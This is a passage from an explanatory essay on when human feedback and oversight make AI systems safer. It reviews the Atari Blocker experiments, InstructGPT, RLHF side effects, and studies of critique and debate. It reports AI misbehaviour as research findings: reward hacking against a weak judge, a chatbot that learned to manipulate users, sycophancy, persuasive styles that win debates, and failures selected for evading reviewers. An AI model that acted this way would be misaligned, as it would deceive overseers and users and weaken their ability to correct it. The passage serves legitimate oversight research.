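where t is the time a person needs per frame, ρ is the number of frames watched for each attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which comes to about four and a half hours. But once the policy had learned to avoid the zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from such a policy would take 110 days. For falls from ledges in Montezuma's Revenge, they estimated at least a year. Oversight thus becomes more expensive per example as the system gets safer, and the remaining failures are the ones people have seen least.

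The experiment also used only catastrophes that someone could prevent at the last moment. A driver might be able to brake before hitting a pedestrian, but it may be too late to correct a decision to overtake on a blind bend. The researchers set the Blocker to stop doubtful actions as well as clearly dangerous ones. This is consistent with the argument for deferring to people who want to stop a machine, since an unnecessary safe move does little harm.

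Training physical robots still takes this kind of attention. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), current methods generally rely on an operator to watch the robot, decide when to step in and make the correction. The paper's method gives those jobs to an intervention agent that learns alongside the policy, and keeps human takeover as a fallback. This should save time, but the agent could have gaps like the Blocker's, and the person would still have to notice them.

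### InstructGPT and later tests

Most chatbots have nobody ready to block a bad answer, so the safety gain from human involvement has to come from training. OpenAI's InstructGPT was an early success. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how about 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs, and how OpenAI used both to train GPT-3.

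On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often on the TruthfulQA questions about misconceptions, and produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when told to be respectful. Two tests of social bias showed no significant improvement. GPT-3 had been trained on neither the human example answers nor the human rankings used for InstructGPT, so these comparisons don't show how much each contributed.

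Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, separated the two steps. They took four open models with up to about 7 billion parameters and trained them on roughly 100,000 of Anthropic's published comparisons, first to copy the preferred answers and then to favour them over the rejected ones. The results were worse than OpenAI's:

- The models became better at recognising immoral acts. The share they failed to recognise fell from 56.8% to about 39%.
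- Toxicity showed no clear change. The preferred answers were less toxic than the rejected ones, but 5.7% were still highly toxic, so copying them could undo what the comparisons taught.
- Agreement with stereotypes rose from under 40% to over 80%, and accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25%. Most of both changes came from the copying step.
- The models revealed private information 12% more often, mainly after training on the comparisons.

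Some of the improvement in ethics may not be real. Li and colleagues asked the models whether they agreed with a stereotype, and counted "yes" as bias. They also asked whether an immoral act was against human morality, and counted "no" as a failure. Every act on the list was immoral, so a model that had learned to say "yes" more often would score as both more biased and more ethical. The researchers suggest that sycophancy explains the rise in bias.

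InstructGPT's contractors passed a screening test and wrote their own examples. In the data that Li and colleagues used, language models wrote the answers and people only chose between them. That might explain why truthfulness improved in InstructGPT but fell in Li and colleagues' study, though the models and tests also differed. Training on human preferences doesn't guarantee a safety gain, even when the preferences include judgments about harm.

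### Helping people to judge

If people miss too many mistakes, an AI might help them catch more. A model can critique an answer by pointing out possible flaws before the person decides. Two AI systems can also debate, arguing for opposing answers while the person picks the winner. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one when an opponent is looking for mistakes.

Results up to 2024 were mixed. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of code, beat individual people, but that people working with it did no better than it did alone. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on debate. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates helped when the debaters had read a text that the judge couldn't see.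 Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found the same year that debate without that advantage didn't consistently beat a judge answering alone.

More recent trials have tested whether people add anything to an AI that is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. A chatbot answered 75% of the questions correctly by itself. People got 55% right on their own and 71% after talking to the chatbot, so they would have done better to accept its first answer every time. Showing people arguments for both answers before they talked to the chatbot didn't significantly change their overall accuracy. It made them more accurate on the questions the chatbot had got wrong, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

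Jain and colleagues got a better result by asking people only about the cases where the AI was unsure. They used an AI checker on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The checker looked up each claim many times, and they measured its confidence by how often its verdicts agreed. It was right on 87.7% of all the sentences, but on only 60.5% of the 280 where its confidence was lowest. A majority vote of people was right on 71.3% of those. Using people for those 280 sentences and the AI for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

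The researchers then tried different kinds of help on the difficult sentences. Showing people the AI's search results and selected quotations raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right, and didn't lower it when the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong. With the quotations alone, the combined accuracy rose to 91.3%.

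Some of that last gain may have come from practice. People from earlier rounds could take part again, and in a later round, raters from the same pool reached a combined accuracy of 90.3% without help. By then the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. So developers would have to keep testing an aid as their raters gain experience.

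The 2026 trial by Carro and colleagues had more encouraging results for debate. It tested people on claims about unfamiliar technologies, and recruited them so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8% for people who questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer in some sessions and the wrong one in others. Combining several people's votes after a debate, weighted by confidence, gave 65.3% accuracy.

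The size of the debate effect is uncertain. Accuracy rose from 41% (38 of 92 people) to 57.6% (53 of 92), but guessing between the two possible answers would have raised it to about 50%. The final figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it isn't clearly better than guessing or than the single adviser's result. Still, the improvement is statistically significant, and voting improved accuracy too. When the researchers used AI models as judges, debate helped some and hurt others.

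A skilled debater can also win votes without having the better case. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. Changing one side's style of argument, while keeping the story's evidence the same, moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was accusing the right person. The researchers kept only changes that swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical style change might matter less. But training selects for whatever wins, so it could find such styles without anyone choosing them.

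### Conditions for a net gain

These cases suggest five conditions under which human input is more likely to make a system safer. None is sufficient alone.

**People can see what matters.** Jain and colleagues' quotations helped because they gave raters something to check, as the white lines did for people judging the robot hand. But people can still reach the wrong conclusion after seeing relevant evidence. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, participants could research a model's long answers online, and they became more confident in the answers afterwards, even the wrong ones. More information may therefore lower the miss rate, or it may only make people more confident when they miss an error.

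**A person helps when their mistakes differ from the ones training rewards.** A reviewer who makes the same mistakes as the reward model adds little protection. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap between human and AI mistakes on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous and whether a model was being deceptive. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3%. On 12.7% of all questions, the people were right and Claude was wrong. If their mistakes had been independent, that figure would have been about 22%, so the overlap was considerable. The mistakes of two AI models, Claude and Gemini, overlapped even more.

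Always choosing correctly between the people's answers and Claude's would have given 78% accuracy. The researchers' methods for choosing did slightly worse, on average, than always using the more accurate of the two. AI help also made people's mistakes more like the AI's. When people saw a list of possible answers from Claude, their overall accuracy hardly changed, but their accuracy on the questions Claude got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, so they corrected it on only about 7% of all questions. The researchers caution that they compared separate groups observationally, so other differences may have contributed. Even so, this is the strongest evidence against judging an aid by overall accuracy, because the person is there to make those corrections.

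**Feedback continues as behaviour changes.** The endless Pong rallies and the Road Runner policy that found its corner long after the overseers had stopped watching both support this condition. The best counterexample comes from the same Atari experiments, where a Pong Blocker trained on four hours of human decisions never needed more, and stopped even a policy that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. A simple danger that always looks the same may need to be taught only once. Continuing feedback can also do harm if people reward the wrong thing. Williams and colleagues' chatbot got new ratings in every round of training and learned from them to manipulate users.

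**Optimisation pressure is limited.** In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while the judge's approval kept rising. Stopping training there would have kept the gain in accuracy. When a second copy of the model criticised each solution before the judge decided, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed high for much longer.

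A better check can therefore withstand more optimisation pressure. But the runs with a critic used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch for solving problems, so weaker optimisation may explain part of the improvement. Without a cap on the length of its criticisms, the critic won almost every time by writing more, because the judge favoured long arguments. No people took part, and people might be less swayed by length than this judge, or easier to persuade in other ways.

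Limiting optimisation can't prevent damage that occurs before optimisation starts. In Li and colleagues' models, most of the increase in bias came from learning to copy preferred answers, before the models were trained on comparisons or against a reward model. A developer who monitored only the later stage would have missed the main cause.

**Someone checks the result with a measure that training didn't use.** Kenton and colleagues could only tell that accuracy was falling because they had the correct answers and had kept them out of training. From the judge's scores alone, training would have seemed to be making steady progress. OpenAI's A/B tests of the sycophantic GPT-4o didn't provide such a measure.

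A separate measure can still miss the failure, as public tests did when Williams and colleagues' chatbot manipulated only a few users. Developers could estimate how often reviewers miss failures by giving them outputs already known to be unsafe. Those outputs would have to resemble what the policy produces now, because a reviewer who catches 80% of last year's failures may catch far fewer of the failures that training has since selected for getting past reviewers.

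The check also has to be repeated for each new system. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games. Debate did best, but all four succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger relative to its overseer. A team of reviewers could therefore pass the break-even test with one model and fail it with the next, even if their skill hasn't changed.
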